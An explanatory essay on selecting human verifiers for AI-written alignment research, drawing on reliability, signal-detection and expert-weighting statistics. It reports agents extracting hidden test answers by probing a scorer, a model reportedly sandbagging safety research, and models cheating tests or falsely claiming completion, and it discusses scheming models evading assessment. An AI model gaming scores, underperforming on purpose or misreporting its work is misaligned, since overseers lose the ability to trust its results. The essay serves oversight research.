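# Selecting and training human verifiers for AI-generated alignment research

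## The human part of automated alignment research

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems do what their developers intend. Much of it deals with failures that anyone can recognise, such as a model agreeing with a user's false belief because agreement earns approval, or passing a programming test by tampering with the test. Researchers write evaluations for such behaviour, train models to avoid it and look for its causes in the models' inner workings. They also work on the problem of how people could tell whether a system more capable than themselves was pursuing its own aims, for which there is no good test yet.

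Until recently, people did nearly all of this work themselves. AI agents, models that can write code, launch experiments and work for hours on their own, now do a growing part of it. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October, agents at OpenAI completed without help an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

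The clearest example on the alignment side comes from the AI company Anthropic. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), set nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 to work on weak-to-strong supervision: how to train a strong model when the only teacher available is a weaker model that often gets the answers wrong. The problem is a small stand-in for people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. It also has a score, the performance gap recovered:

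PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

Here "student" is the strong model's accuracy after training with the method under test, and "ceiling" is its accuracy after training on correct answers. A method scores 0 if the student is only as accurate as its teacher, and 1 if it reaches the ceiling. Two of the authors spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer, and the best method scored 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000 in computing and model fees.

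People still chose the problem, built the datasets and decided how to score the results in this experiment. They also gave each agent a different, loosely worded direction to start from. Agents without assigned directions crowded into a few approaches and ended with lower scores. Afterwards, the researchers had to find out what the agents had actually done. On a mathematics dataset, the agents noticed that the most frequent answer to a problem is often the right one, which made the weak teacher unnecessary. On a coding dataset, they ran the programs to see which worked. They also extracted hidden test answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose.

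The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks. A common safeguard, a second test set drawn from somewhat different data, failed to catch some of them. The 0.97 comes from the chat data, which the researchers used because it resisted such tricks better. They also tried one of the agents' best ideas in Anthropic's production training. The gain was half a point, which is within the noise, but they suspect the problem was how they adapted the idea more than the idea itself.

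### Verifying and direction-setting

People still have two jobs, verifying research and setting its direction. Verifiers judge whether a piece of AI-generated research is sound and what it shows. The second judgment is easy to forget, but a correct score of 0.97 can still leave open whether the method would work on a much larger model. Setting direction means deciding which questions the AI workers should pursue and how much effort each gets. OpenAI describes its own division of labour similarly, with staff choosing research priorities, picking out the ideas and results worth following up, and deciding on deployment.

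Both jobs use research judgment, the ability to tell better research from worse, whether or not it has been done yet. Researchers often call this taste, and they disagree about how much of it direction-setting still needs. Wen and colleagues suggest that where a score exists, trying many different things may work as well as taste. Chen, Wen and Kirchner found in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026) that agents starting from experienced researchers' ideas did no better than agents that chose their own. But these findings are about choosing a method after people have picked the problem and the score.

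### Where clear criteria run out

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute try to describe what happens when there is no such score. They call a task crisp if people can verify success and experts reliably agree on the answer, as with a mathematical proof. The weak-to-strong problem is close to crisp. A fuzzy task lacks clear criteria, but people can still judge some fuzzy tasks reliably. For example, they label pictures of buses reliably even though nobody can write down exactly what makes something a picture of a bus. Problems arise with hard-to-supervise tasks, which are fuzzy tasks that people systematically misjudge.

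Suppose researchers train a small model to deceive and show that a certain test catches it. Experts will disagree about how much evidence this result provides about a far more capable model that nobody trained to deceive, and no available experiment settles the question. Their errors may also all lean the same way, which would make the task hard to supervise rather than merely difficult. A laboratory could reduce random errors by asking more people and averaging their answers, but averaging would not remove a shared bias.

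*Three types of automated alignment work* (Owen Cotton-Barratt, 2026) divides the field into empirical research, direct work and conceptual research. Empirical alignment research designs and runs experiments for a given notion of what researchers are aiming for. Cotton-Barratt expects agents to do a lot of this soon, because the skills overlap heavily with those of ordinary AI research, which companies are automating anyway. Direct alignment work is the engineering that makes a particular system more aligned, for instance by auditing its training data or monitoring it during training. Conceptual alignment research works out what the aim is, how to reach it and how to measure progress towards it. He writes that conceptual research is trickier to automate because there is no verifiable signal of what counts as progress.

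Cotton-Barratt classifies the design of benchmarks and metrics as conceptual research. In practice, the people who run experiments also design the metrics, and he grants that this is often the hardest part of their work. By his classification, the weak-to-strong agents did the empirical part of a project after people had finished the conceptual part. Wen and colleagues interpret their own result similarly. They think the bottleneck is moving from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can optimize for without overfitting.

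Human judgment then matters most where it is hardest to check. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), for example, presents a benchmark of safety research proposals that could be scored only against experts' preferences. Direct alignment work raises a similar difficulty. Cotton-Barratt regards a system helping with its own training as the limit of such work. Before a system does this, someone must be confident that it is already aligned enough to be trusted with the task.

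### How errors could pass unseen

Bowkis and colleagues work backwards from what they call the overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that a new model is not scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). Somebody has to make this estimate before a company deploys the model. It could be a formal safety case, a risk report or one person's considered opinion, but it has to be calibrated, so that among models given a 1% chance of scheming, about one in a hundred turn out to be schemers. In the plan they examine, each generation of agents helps people study and assess the next, which then helps assess the one after, so one bad assessment can spoil those that follow.

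They assume throughout that the agents are not sabotaging the work, to show that the plan could fail even without sabotage. This assumption favors the plan. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) reports that OpenAI has disclosed catching GPT-6 Astra sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, on safety research tasks.

Researchers can't safely give an advanced model the chance to do serious harm and watch what it does, so they study proxies, such as honesty tests, experiments on weaker models and readings of a model's internal activity. They then judge what the proxies imply, and that judgment is hard to supervise. If people make consistent mistakes in it, agents trained on their verdicts will reproduce those mistakes, and the same people will approve the result on review.

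Then somebody has to combine the pieces, and this can go wrong even if every piece is right. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that a model is not scheming, but that all implicitly depend on the same theory of how models behave. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the odds of scheming start out even, and each paper reports a result that is twice as likely from a harmless model as from a scheming one. If the papers are independent, the odds shift by a factor of 2 to the tenth power, or 1,024, and the probability of scheming falls to about 0.1%. But suppose the shared theory has a one in ten chance of being false, in which case a scheming model would produce the same reassuring results as a harmless one. The probability of scheming is then about 9%, even though a verifier who checked the ten papers one at a time would find nothing wrong with any of them.

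In other sciences, errors of judgment are tolerable because later work corrects them. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, until experiments and then relativity theory led them to abandon the idea. Alignment researchers can't safely rely on later correction, because an overoptimistic assessment can lead a company to deploy a dangerous model before anyone finds the mistake.

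Human alignment research has all these weaknesses too. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect errors in AI research to be harder to see:

- Training rewards agents for work that human judges approve of, so the errors that remain are concentrated among those that judges miss.
- Agents make mistakes that a person would be unlikely to make, and reviewers do not think to look for them. An agent might name a file `scheming_test.py` and so give the test away to the model taking it.
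- Copies of a model share weights, data and training, which makes their errors more alike than those of separate human researchers.
- Agents produce a great volume of work, which multiplies the hidden connections between papers and presses reviewers to hurry.
- An argument for the safety of a superhuman system may use concepts that people cannot follow at all.

Little of this is based on measurement. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' figures for models from spring 2026. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. But on an impossible task, the checker knows in advance that any claimed success is false. The figures show that agents misreport their work, but they don't measure how often a competent reviewer would miss an error in an AI-written alignment paper, or whether the same reviewer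 would miss fewer in a human-written one. That comparison is central to the argument, and Bowkis and colleagues give reasons for it but no data.

The reasons are not equally strong. The argument from training needs only two premises that are hard to deny, that training follows human approval and that human approval is sometimes wrong in a consistent direction. Fortune (2026) reported that experiments per OpenAI researcher reached a record in mid-August, which makes it at least plausible that volume is putting pressure on reviewers. The unpredicted tricks in the weak-to-strong experiment give some support to the idea of alien mistakes, although the researchers caught them. The concern that AI will produce arguments humans cannot understand is still a forecast. Wen and colleagues could follow what their agents proposed, and checking it took them far less time than inventing it would have.

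Bowkis and colleagues mainly consider two remedies, both of which are ways of training better agents. One is to train agents on easier tasks and rely on the skill carrying over to harder ones. The other is scalable oversight, which uses AI help to break a hard judgment into easier ones. They mention selecting and training human judges only in passing, and expect it to fall short because human judgment is fundamentally limited. They may be right, but better judges would still help with both remedies. Checking whether a skill has carried over requires a person or procedure that can score the hard task. With scalable oversight, Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that some of the smaller judgments will still be fuzzy, and a person will have to make them.

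### Judging the work and judging its source

A verifier can evaluate the process that produced a paper as well as the paper itself. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith draws this distinction in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). A reader can check a string theory textbook by working through the physics, or by looking at the authors' reputations and how the book was reviewed. Most real checking combines the two. For example, a detective may believe Bob's alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because Bob doesn't seem able to invent a story that good. The detail would be very weak evidence if Bob were a superintelligence, because he could probably invent such a story.

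This explains why people who judge their colleagues' research well might do worse with an agent's. They usually have good reason to think that a colleague is trying to get things right, and they rely on this without noticing. They have less reason to think so of an agent, so they have to depend more on examining the output itself. Carlsmith sees two ways to gain more reason to trust an agent. Researchers can study how agents behave on increasingly difficult tasks that people can still check, and infer how they will behave on tasks that people can't check. They can also develop tools that reveal what a model is trying to do. Either way, a verifier would need to know something about the agent as well as the subject of the paper.

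Carlsmith is more hopeful than Bowkis and colleagues because he thinks experiments can check much of the work and proofs can check some of it. He sees a good deal of alignment research as normal science, like biology or physics, where people have a fairly strong record of telling good work from bad. It is easier in some respects, because researchers have freer access to a model's behaviour and internals than neuroscientists have to a brain, and their experiments run at computer speed. The initial target is also modest, since the agents need only be as good as the best human researchers, and such agents' work should be much easier to judge than a superintelligence's. Agents that did empirical work well could then help find better ways to check conceptual work. For example, they could plant mistakes in philosophical arguments and test which kinds of AI assistance help people find them.

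The two accounts differ on how far alignment research can rely on the parts that can be checked. Bowkis and colleagues point out that tasks that look crisp contain hidden judgment calls. For example, an agent searching a model for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to set up the situation and how to interpret what happens. Carlsmith accepts that combining evidence into a safety case is partly conceptual work, and that people have a fairly weak record in conceptual fields such as philosophy and futurism. He also accepts that a flawed safety case, unlike a failed training run, may allow no second attempt. So on both accounts people still make some of the most important judgments, at least for a time, and these are the ones that experiments and proofs are least able to settle.

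A laboratory has to decide who should judge AI-generated alignment research, and how to tell whether they are the right people. Its most senior researchers are the obvious candidates, but Carlsmith notes that people in the field disagree about which existing alignment research is good, and asks by whose standard anyone would count as a top expert. The most senior researchers also may not be the ones with a record of correct predictions or skill at finding errors.

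## How skill at judging research can be measured

A laboratory can test its candidates instead of going by seniority. It gives them papers, then compares their verdicts with one another and with what it already knows about the papers, perhaps because it planted some of the flaws itself. The statistics for this come mostly from psychology, medicine and weather forecasting. They measure four properties that people often lump together as good judgment:

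- Reliability is how consistently judges, or one judge on two occasions, score the same work.
- Validity is how closely judgments track a criterion, such as a later result or a known planted error.
- Calibration is the match between the probabilities a judge states and how often the judge turns out right.
- Discrimination is the ability to give different verdicts to cases that differ in fact.

A verifier can have one of reliability, validity, calibration and discrimination without another. A verifier who scores papers by how polished the writing is may give a paper the same score in March and in June. Those scores are reliable, but if polish has nothing to do with soundness, their validity is zero. If 20 of 100 papers are flawed, a verifier who gives every paper a 20% chance of being flawed is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish the flawed papers from the sound ones. A verifier who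 is certain that every sound paper is flawed and every flawed paper is sound discriminates perfectly but has the worst possible validity, because every verdict is wrong.

Petersen (2024) notes in *Validity* that the same scores can be more valid for one purpose than for another. For example, a panel's ratings might predict which papers other researchers will cite but be useless for predicting which results will replicate.

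### How consistently judges score

Classical test theory treats a score X as the sum of a true score T and a random error E. Lewis (2018), in *CTT and Reliability*, defines reliability as the squared correlation between X and T, which is also the share of the variance in scores that comes from true scores:

reliability = Corr(X, T)² = Var(T) / Var(X)

A paper's "true score" is the average score it would get over many repeated ratings. The name is misleading because the average includes mistakes that all the judges share, such as overrating papers with large datasets.

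Researchers usually estimate reliability with the intraclass correlation (ICC), the correlation between one rating of a paper and another rating of the same paper. In general form it is the variance between papers divided by that variance plus any unwanted variance. What counts as unwanted depends on how the laboratory will use the scores. If each paper goes to a single judge, a harsh judge will fail papers that a lenient one would pass, so differences in harshness count against reliability. If the same judges rate every paper and the laboratory only wants a ranking, those differences do no harm. The two cases call for different formulas:

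agreement ICC = V(papers) / [V(papers) + V(judges) + V(rest)]

consistency ICC = V(papers) / [V(papers) + V(rest)]

The choice of intraclass correlation (ICC) can change the result a great deal. Shrout and Fleiss (1979), in *Intraclass Correlations*, give an example in which four judges rate six targets. Their figures imply a variance of about 2.56 between targets and 5.25 between judges, with a residual variance of 1.02, so the agreement ICC is 0.29 and the consistency ICC is 0.71. A third version, meant for studies in which different judges rate each target, gives 0.17 on the same data. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend calculating all three. If the values are nearly equal, the judges don't differ systematically. Researchers should report both consistency and agreement if consistency is higher, because the gap reflects systematic differences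 between judges.

These formulas assume numerical ratings with independent, normally distributed errors. The ICC also depends on how much the papers vary in quality. If true scores and errors both have a variance of 1, the ICC is 0.5. If the laboratory first removes the obviously good and obviously bad papers, and the variance of true scores falls to 0.25, the same judges have an ICC of 0.2.

For yes-or-no verdicts, the percentage of papers on which two judges agree is a poor measure, because judges who rarely flag anything will agree on most papers by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

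κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of papers on which the judges agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each flagged papers at random, at their usual rate. Suppose two judges each flag 10 papers out of 100, and only 2 papers are on both lists. They agree on 84 papers, but they would agree on about 82 by chance (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82), so kappa is (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.11. Kappa is only meaningful if the judges worked separately, because if they talked first, it partly measures how persuasive one of them was.

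### How reliability limits validity

Validity is often expressed as the correlation between a judge's scores X and a criterion Y. If the judge's random errors have nothing to do with the criterion, only the true-score part of X can correlate with it:

Corr(X, Y) = √reliability × Corr(T, Y)

The validity of a judge's scores cannot exceed the square root of their reliability, because no correlation is greater than 1. If the reliability is 0.30, the validity can be at most 0.55. Noise in the criterion lowers the limit further. If the criterion is a later panel rating with a reliability of 0.50, the highest expected validity is √(0.30 × 0.50), or 0.39. Low observed validity may therefore be due to an unreliable criterion rather than a poor judge.

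This rule is easy to misapply when experts disagree. A low correlation between judges limits how good the average judge can be, but not how good the best one can be. Suppose that in a large pool, one verifier in ten is always right and the rest score at random. Two verifiers drawn from the pool would correlate at 0.01 on average, and the average verifier's validity would be 0.1, the square root of 0.01. But a laboratory that could identify the one in ten would have perfect verifiers. An individual verifier's limit depends on how consistently that person scores the same paper twice. This consistency is also hard to measure well, because people who remember their first verdict will tend to repeat it.

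### Separating skill from strictness

The percentage of papers a verifier judges correctly is a poor measure of skill when most papers are sound. Suppose 20 of 100 AI-written papers have a serious flaw. Verifier A flags 12 of the 20 flawed papers and 16 of the 80 sound ones, and so judges 76% of the papers correctly. Verifier B flags 16 of the flawed papers and 32 of the sound ones, and so judges 64% correctly. Someone who passed every paper without reading it would score higher than both, at 80%.

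Signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study perception, offers a better comparison. It assumes that each paper arouses some degree of suspicion in the verifier, who flags the paper if the suspicion passes a threshold. Flawed papers arouse more suspicion on average, but the two groups overlap. Skill is the distance between the two averages, and strictness is where the verifier puts the threshold. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas:

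d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

H, the hit rate, is the share of flawed papers the verifier flags, and F, the false-alarm rate, is the share of sound papers the verifier flags. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean. A d′ of 0 means the verifier cannot tell flawed papers from sound ones. The response bias, c, is negative for a verifier inclined to flag papers and positive for one inclined to pass them.

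| | Verifier A | Verifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate H | 12/20 = 0.60 | 16/20 = 0.80 |
| False-alarm rate F | 16/80 = 0.20 | 32/80 = 0.40 |
| z(H) and z(F) | 0.25 and −0.84 | 0.84 and −0.25 |
| d′ | about 1.1 | about 1.1 |
| c | 0.29 | −0.29 |
| Papers passed | 72 | 52 |
| Flawed papers among those passed | 8 (11%) | 4 (8%) |

The verifiers are equally skilled, but B is stricter. B catches 4 more flawed papers than A and flags 16 more sound ones. The laboratory should prefer B if missing a flaw does more than four times as much harm as flagging a sound paper. This is likely if a flag only leads to a second reading, while a missed flaw could end up in the evidence for deploying a model. A is the better choice if second readers are scarce, or if a flag is enough to end a promising project. The threshold also depends on how common flaws are. If only 5 papers in 100 were flawed, B would catch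 one more than A and flag 19 more sound ones.

The laboratory might not need to choose between A and B. Stanislaw and Todorov cite jury research in which instructions about reasonable doubt changed how willing jurors were to convict, but not how well they told the guilty from the innocent. Similarly, a laboratory might get B's results from A by asking A to flag more, but raising d′ would take a better verifier or better training. Stanislaw and Todorov also report that quality-control inspectors often catch fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, usually because their threshold has moved, not because they have become worse at seeing faults. A laboratory that noticed the same decline in its verifiers would need to know which had happened before choosing a remedy.

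Differences in strictness also lower agreement. Even if B flagged every paper that A flagged, they would disagree about 20 papers and their kappa would be only 0.59. In 1949 the president of a North American radiologists' society noted that colleagues also classified the same X-rays differently. Nobody could explain this until researchers found that it was partly due to differing thresholds. Radiologists responded by reading every image with a low threshold first, then rereading the suspicious ones with a high threshold.

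The claim that A and B are equally skilled assumes that suspicion follows a normal curve in both groups of papers and varies equally in both. The second assumption is doubtful because some flaws are blatant and others nearly invisible, so suspicion may well vary more among flawed papers than among sound ones. If it does, a verifier's d′ would change with the threshold, and two verifiers with equal d′ might not be equally skilled. Small samples also make d′ imprecise. Two more catches would have raised A's d′ from 1.1 to 1.4, and a verifier who catches all 20 flaws has an infinite z(H). A common fix for infinite values is to add 0.5 to the numbers of hits and false alarms, and 1 to the numbers of flawed and sound papers.

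The laboratory can check the assumption of equal variation with ratings, but not with yes-or-no verdicts. If verifiers rate their suspicion from 1 to 6, the laboratory can calculate a hit rate and a false-alarm rate for each possible cut-off and plot them against each other. The area under the curve is the chance that the verifier would pick out the flawed paper from a pair in which only one is flawed. It ranges from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect skill. For A and B it would be about 0.78 if the assumptions hold. The laboratory could also present such pairs and count correct choices, so that a verifier's strictness wouldn't affect the score.

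### Scoring probabilities

Verifiers can also state how likely each paper is to be flawed. The usual measure of accuracy is then the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the probabilities and the outcomes:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here N is the number of papers, pᵢ is the stated probability that paper i is flawed, and yᵢ is 1 if it is flawed and 0 if it is sound. A lower score is better, and 0 is perfect. A verifier who believes a paper has a 30% chance of being flawed gets the best expected score by saying 30%, so exaggerating makes the expected score worse.

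A single number can't show what a verifier is doing wrong. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, explains how to split the score into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

calibration error = Σ (nₖ/N)(Pₖ − fₖ)²

resolution = Σ (nₖ/N)(fₖ − f)²

uncertainty = f(1 − f)

Each sum runs over the different probabilities that the verifier used. The verifier gave probability Pₖ to nₖ papers, of which a share fₖ were flawed, and f is the share of all papers that were flawed. Resolution measures discrimination, so higher resolution improves the score. Forecasters call the calibration error "reliability", but it doesn't measure consistency between judges.

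Take the same 100 papers and a third verifier, C. C gives a probability of 90% to 20 papers, of which 12 are flawed, and 40% to the other 80, of which 8 are flawed. The actual rates are 60% and 10%, so C is 30 points too suspicious in both groups:

calibration error = 0.2 × (0.90 − 0.60)² + 0.8 × (0.40 − 0.10)² = 0.09

resolution = 0.2 × (0.60 − 0.20)² + 0.8 × (0.10 − 0.20)² = 0.04

uncertainty = 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.16

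Brier score = 0.09 − 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.21

The verifier who says 20% every time scores 0.16, which beats C's score without knowing anything about any particular paper. But C is the better hire, because subtracting 30 points from each of C's probabilities removes the calibration error and lowers C's score to 0.12. The weather-forecasting researchers Zhu and Ebert point out that statistical correction can always repair calibration in principle, but can't improve resolution. In practice, the laboratory would need enough of C's past verdicts to estimate the correction, and C's bias would have to stay the same on new kinds of papers.

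The uncertainty term of the Brier score depends only on the share of papers that are flawed. It is 0.25 if half are flawed and about 0.05 if one in twenty is flawed, so Brier scores are comparable only between verifiers who judged the same papers. Siegert adds that the overall rate of flawed papers is often too easy a baseline. If an automated checker already gives useful probabilities, a verifier's contribution is the improvement over the checker.

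The split is also misleading if verifiers use too many different probabilities. If C had given every paper a slightly different probability, each group would contain one paper, and its observed rate would be 0 or 1. Resolution would then be perfect regardless of C's skill. To avoid this, forecasters usually sort the probabilities into a few bins, although the three parts may then no longer add up exactly to the original score. Siegert instead recalibrates the probabilities with a method such as logistic regression and treats the resulting improvement in the score as the calibration error.

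### What averaging adds

A laboratory with unreliable verifiers can average several of them. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability R of the average of m judges, where r is the reliability of one:

R = m × r / [1 + (m − 1) × r]

If one judge's ratings have a reliability of 0.30, it takes the average of ten judges' ratings to reach 0.80. Shrout and Fleiss describe a study in which 30 observers rated how warm people seemed. The average rating had a reliability of 0.90, but a single observer's was below 0.30, and the researcher drew conclusions about single observers anyway. A laboratory would make the same mistake if it tested its verifiers as a panel and then let them approve papers alone.

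The formula assumes that the judges are interchangeable and that their errors are independent. If they all make the same mistake about a paper, the formula counts the mistake as part of the true score, and reliability goes up. Two imaginary panels illustrate the effect. In both, the real quality of the papers has a variance of 1 and each judge's errors have a variance of 3, so every judge has a validity of 0.50. The errors are independent in one panel, but all the judges in the other share a third of their error variance.

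| Judges averaged | Reliability, independent errors | Validity, independent errors | Reliability, partly shared errors | Validity, partly shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.71 |

The panel with shared errors agrees more but is right less often, so a laboratory that chose between the panels by their reliability would choose the wrong one. Clemen and Winkler showed that if the errors of any two judges correlate at ρ, J judges are equivalent to J / [1 + (J − 1)ρ] independent ones. In the second panel ρ is one third, so ten judges are equivalent to 2.5 independent ones, and adding more judges could never raise that number above three.

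Experts can make the same mistakes because they often have similar training, read the same papers and discuss them with each other. Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated*, modelled the sources of correlation between judges and found that correlation between the cues judges rely on was central. For example, clean code, careful writing and thorough tables may often occur together in AI-written papers. Verifiers who pay attention to different ones would then still reach similar verdicts, and would all be wrong about a paper that had all three and a fatal flaw.

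This affects whom a laboratory should add to a panel. Broomell and Budescu quote a formula by Hogarth for the validity of an average of J judges, where v is their mean validity and r is the mean correlation between their scores:

validity of the average = √J × v / √[1 + (J − 1) × r]

Five judges with a mean validity of 0.50, whose ratings correlate with one another at 0.50, have a joint validity of 0.65. Five slightly worse judges, with a mean validity of 0.45, reach 0.71 if their ratings correlate at only 0.25. So adding someone with a different background may help more than adding the person with the next-best individual score.

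Broomell and Budescu collected correlations of 0.76 to 0.97 between experts' judgments in medicine, economic modelling and sports forecasting, and concluded that consulting many experts often isn't worthwhile. But experts' judgments also correlate when they are all correct, so a laboratory has to know which verdicts were wrong to find out how much of the correlation comes from shared errors.

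## Scoring judges when the right answer is unknown

A laboratory can measure the reliability of its verifiers without knowing which papers are sound, because it only has to compare their verdicts with one another. To measure validity, calibration or discrimination, it needs a criterion. For hard-to-supervise tasks, this makes selection circular:

1. To find out who judges these tasks well, the laboratory has to score people's verdicts.
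2. To score the verdicts, it needs a criterion.
3. No experiment or proof provides one, so the criterion has to come from somebody's judgment.
4. People systematically misjudge these tasks, so the laboratory must already know whose judgment to trust.

Experts' accuracy is also hard to measure in risk analysis, because analysts turn to experts when other data do not exist (Colson and Cooke 2018, *Expert Elicitation*).

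Eliezer Yudkowsky and John Wentworth have raised a version of this problem about handing alignment research to AI, which *Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to do* (Clymer, 2025) summarises as "garbage in, garbage out". Developers want AI to do this research because they don't know how to do it themselves, so an AI trained on their verdicts will repeat their mistakes. Grading the research may be only a little easier than doing it. In 2021, for example, Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano disagreed about how fast AI would take off, and people who followed the arguments were confused about which of them was right. A laboratory choosing human verifiers could also repeat its own mistakes by hiring the candidates who share its opinions.

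A reply to Carlsmith's essay on automating alignment research describes how such mistakes could build up. In sciences like biology, a few people often work out the answer early from indirect evidence, then gather more until everyone else has to accept it. Philosophers rarely have such evidence, so weak ideas survive. The people who hold them keep their reputations, rise to senior posts and hire others like themselves. If conceptual alignment research works like this, seniority is poor evidence of good judgment.

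Other people can usually confirm a specific flaw that a verifier points out, but nobody can confirm a verdict that the work has no flaws. A laboratory can therefore count a verifier's correct flags, but it can't calculate the verifier's hit rate, because it doesn't know how many flaws everyone missed.

### Waiting for the outcome

The laboratory could record verifiers' verdicts and score them once the outcomes are known. This works for a claim such as "the method will still help on a model ten times larger", if somebody soon trains the larger model. It works badly for the largest risks. *Improving judgments of existential risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes a field with slow feedback on accuracy and few good proxies for long-run outcomes. Some verdicts also can't be scored at all. If a verifier calls a model unsafe and the laboratory withholds it, nobody learns whether it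 would have done harm.

Conditional forecasts don't fully solve this. Suppose a laboratory asks forecasters how many incidents it will have if it adds a certain monitor, and how many if it doesn't, then scores the forecast that matches what it did. The difference between the two forecasts may not be the monitor's effect. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) explain why in *Reciprocal Scoring*, using the example of mask mandates. A forecaster who thinks that masks save lives may still predict more deaths with a mandate than without, because governments are more likely to impose mandates when a pandemic is severe. Similarly, a laboratory would tend to add the monitor to the models it trusted least.

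### Cooke's classical model

An examiner can instead use questions that have answers the candidates don't know. One way is to plant flaws in papers. The most thoroughly studied way is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke and his colleagues developed for combining experts' estimates. Analysts have used it for nuclear safety, food-borne disease and the long volcanic eruption on Montserrat.

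Experts answer the questions the analyst cares about and a set of seed questions, usually about ten, from the same field. The analyst knows the answers to the seed questions or will soon learn them. In a recent American study, one seed question was how many of the 11,277 ground beef samples that inspectors tested in 2016 contained salmonella. The answer was 200. For each question, experts give three numbers, which they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

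These three numbers create four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values. Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, give the formula for the calibration score:

calibration score = P(χ² ≥ 2n Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ))

Here n is the number of seed questions, pᵢ is the share of true values that should fall in interval i, sᵢ is the share that did, and χ² is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom. The score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. With ten seed questions it falls quickly as more true values land outside the expert's 90% range:

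| True values in the four intervals | Outside the 90% range | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 5, 0 | 1 | 0.68 |
| 2, 3, 3, 2 | 4 | 0.10 |
| 3, 2, 2, 3 | 6 | 0.002 |

Experts could protect this score by giving very wide ranges, so the model also has an information score:

information = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/rᵢ)

The analyst chooses a range that extends somewhat beyond all the experts' answers and the true value, and rᵢ is the share of that range that interval i covers. Narrower estimates get higher information scores. An expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score times their average information score across the questions, but anyone whose calibration score falls below a cut-off gets no weight. In practice, calibration affects the weights far more than information does because it varies far more between experts. An expert with a calibration score of 0.68 and an information score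 of 1 gets over 100 times the weight of one with scores of 0.002 and 3.

To adapt this for verifiers, a laboratory could ask them to predict the results of experiments that it has run but not published. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) advises analysts to describe the impractical experiment that would settle their question. This often reminds them of similar experiments that someone has already done.

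### Whether weighting helps

Cooke and his co-authors collected 49 studies in which 530 experts answered 580 seed questions. About three-quarters of the experts were so badly calibrated that their estimates would fail a statistical test at the 5% level. The researchers calculated weights for the experts from 80% of a study's seed questions, tested the weighted combination of their estimates on the rest, and repeated this for every possible split. The weighted combination scored higher than an equally weighted one in 42 of the 49 studies. Its calibration was slightly worse, at 0.43 against 0.54, but its estimates were much narrower.

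Weighting experts helped most in panels with at least one well-calibrated expert. It improved the accuracy of their best guesses less. A simple average of best guesses typically had 1.65 times the error of the weighted combination, and 1.46 times the error of an equally weighted combination of the full estimates, which include the experts' uncertainty. Most of the improvement therefore came from asking experts how uncertain they were.

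*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reviews earlier tests, which gave conflicting results. Robert Clemen, who first raised the question, left out one seed question at a time and predicted its answer using weights based on the others. Weighting did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be luck. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage for weighting across 28 studies, then no significant difference across 40.

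Colson and Cooke object that leaving out one question at a time is biased against weighting. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads and another gives it 20%. If it has landed heads and tails equally often, they deserve equal weight, and together they give tails a 50% chance. Leaving out one of the tails gives the first expert four times the weight of the second. This lowers the combined chance of tails to 32%, even though the left-out result is a tail.

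Weighting doesn't always do better in their own tests. In a study labelled San Diego, the weighted combination clearly beat equal weighting on the full set of seed questions, but it scored less than half as well on held-out questions. Bolger and Rowe (2015), in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, criticised the model on other grounds. Cooke (2015) replied in a paper with the same title that they had ignored the public data on experts' performance.

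Choosing people is harder than combining their estimates. One study of ice sheets had 20 experts and 16 seed questions. When Cooke and his co-authors calculated weights from every possible set of 13 of those questions, eight experts received some weight at least once, and seven of those eight received all the weight with some sets and none with others. They conclude that such tests support the weighting method but not any particular set of weights. A laboratory that hired the top scorer on 13 questions might have hired someone else if a few of the questions had been different.

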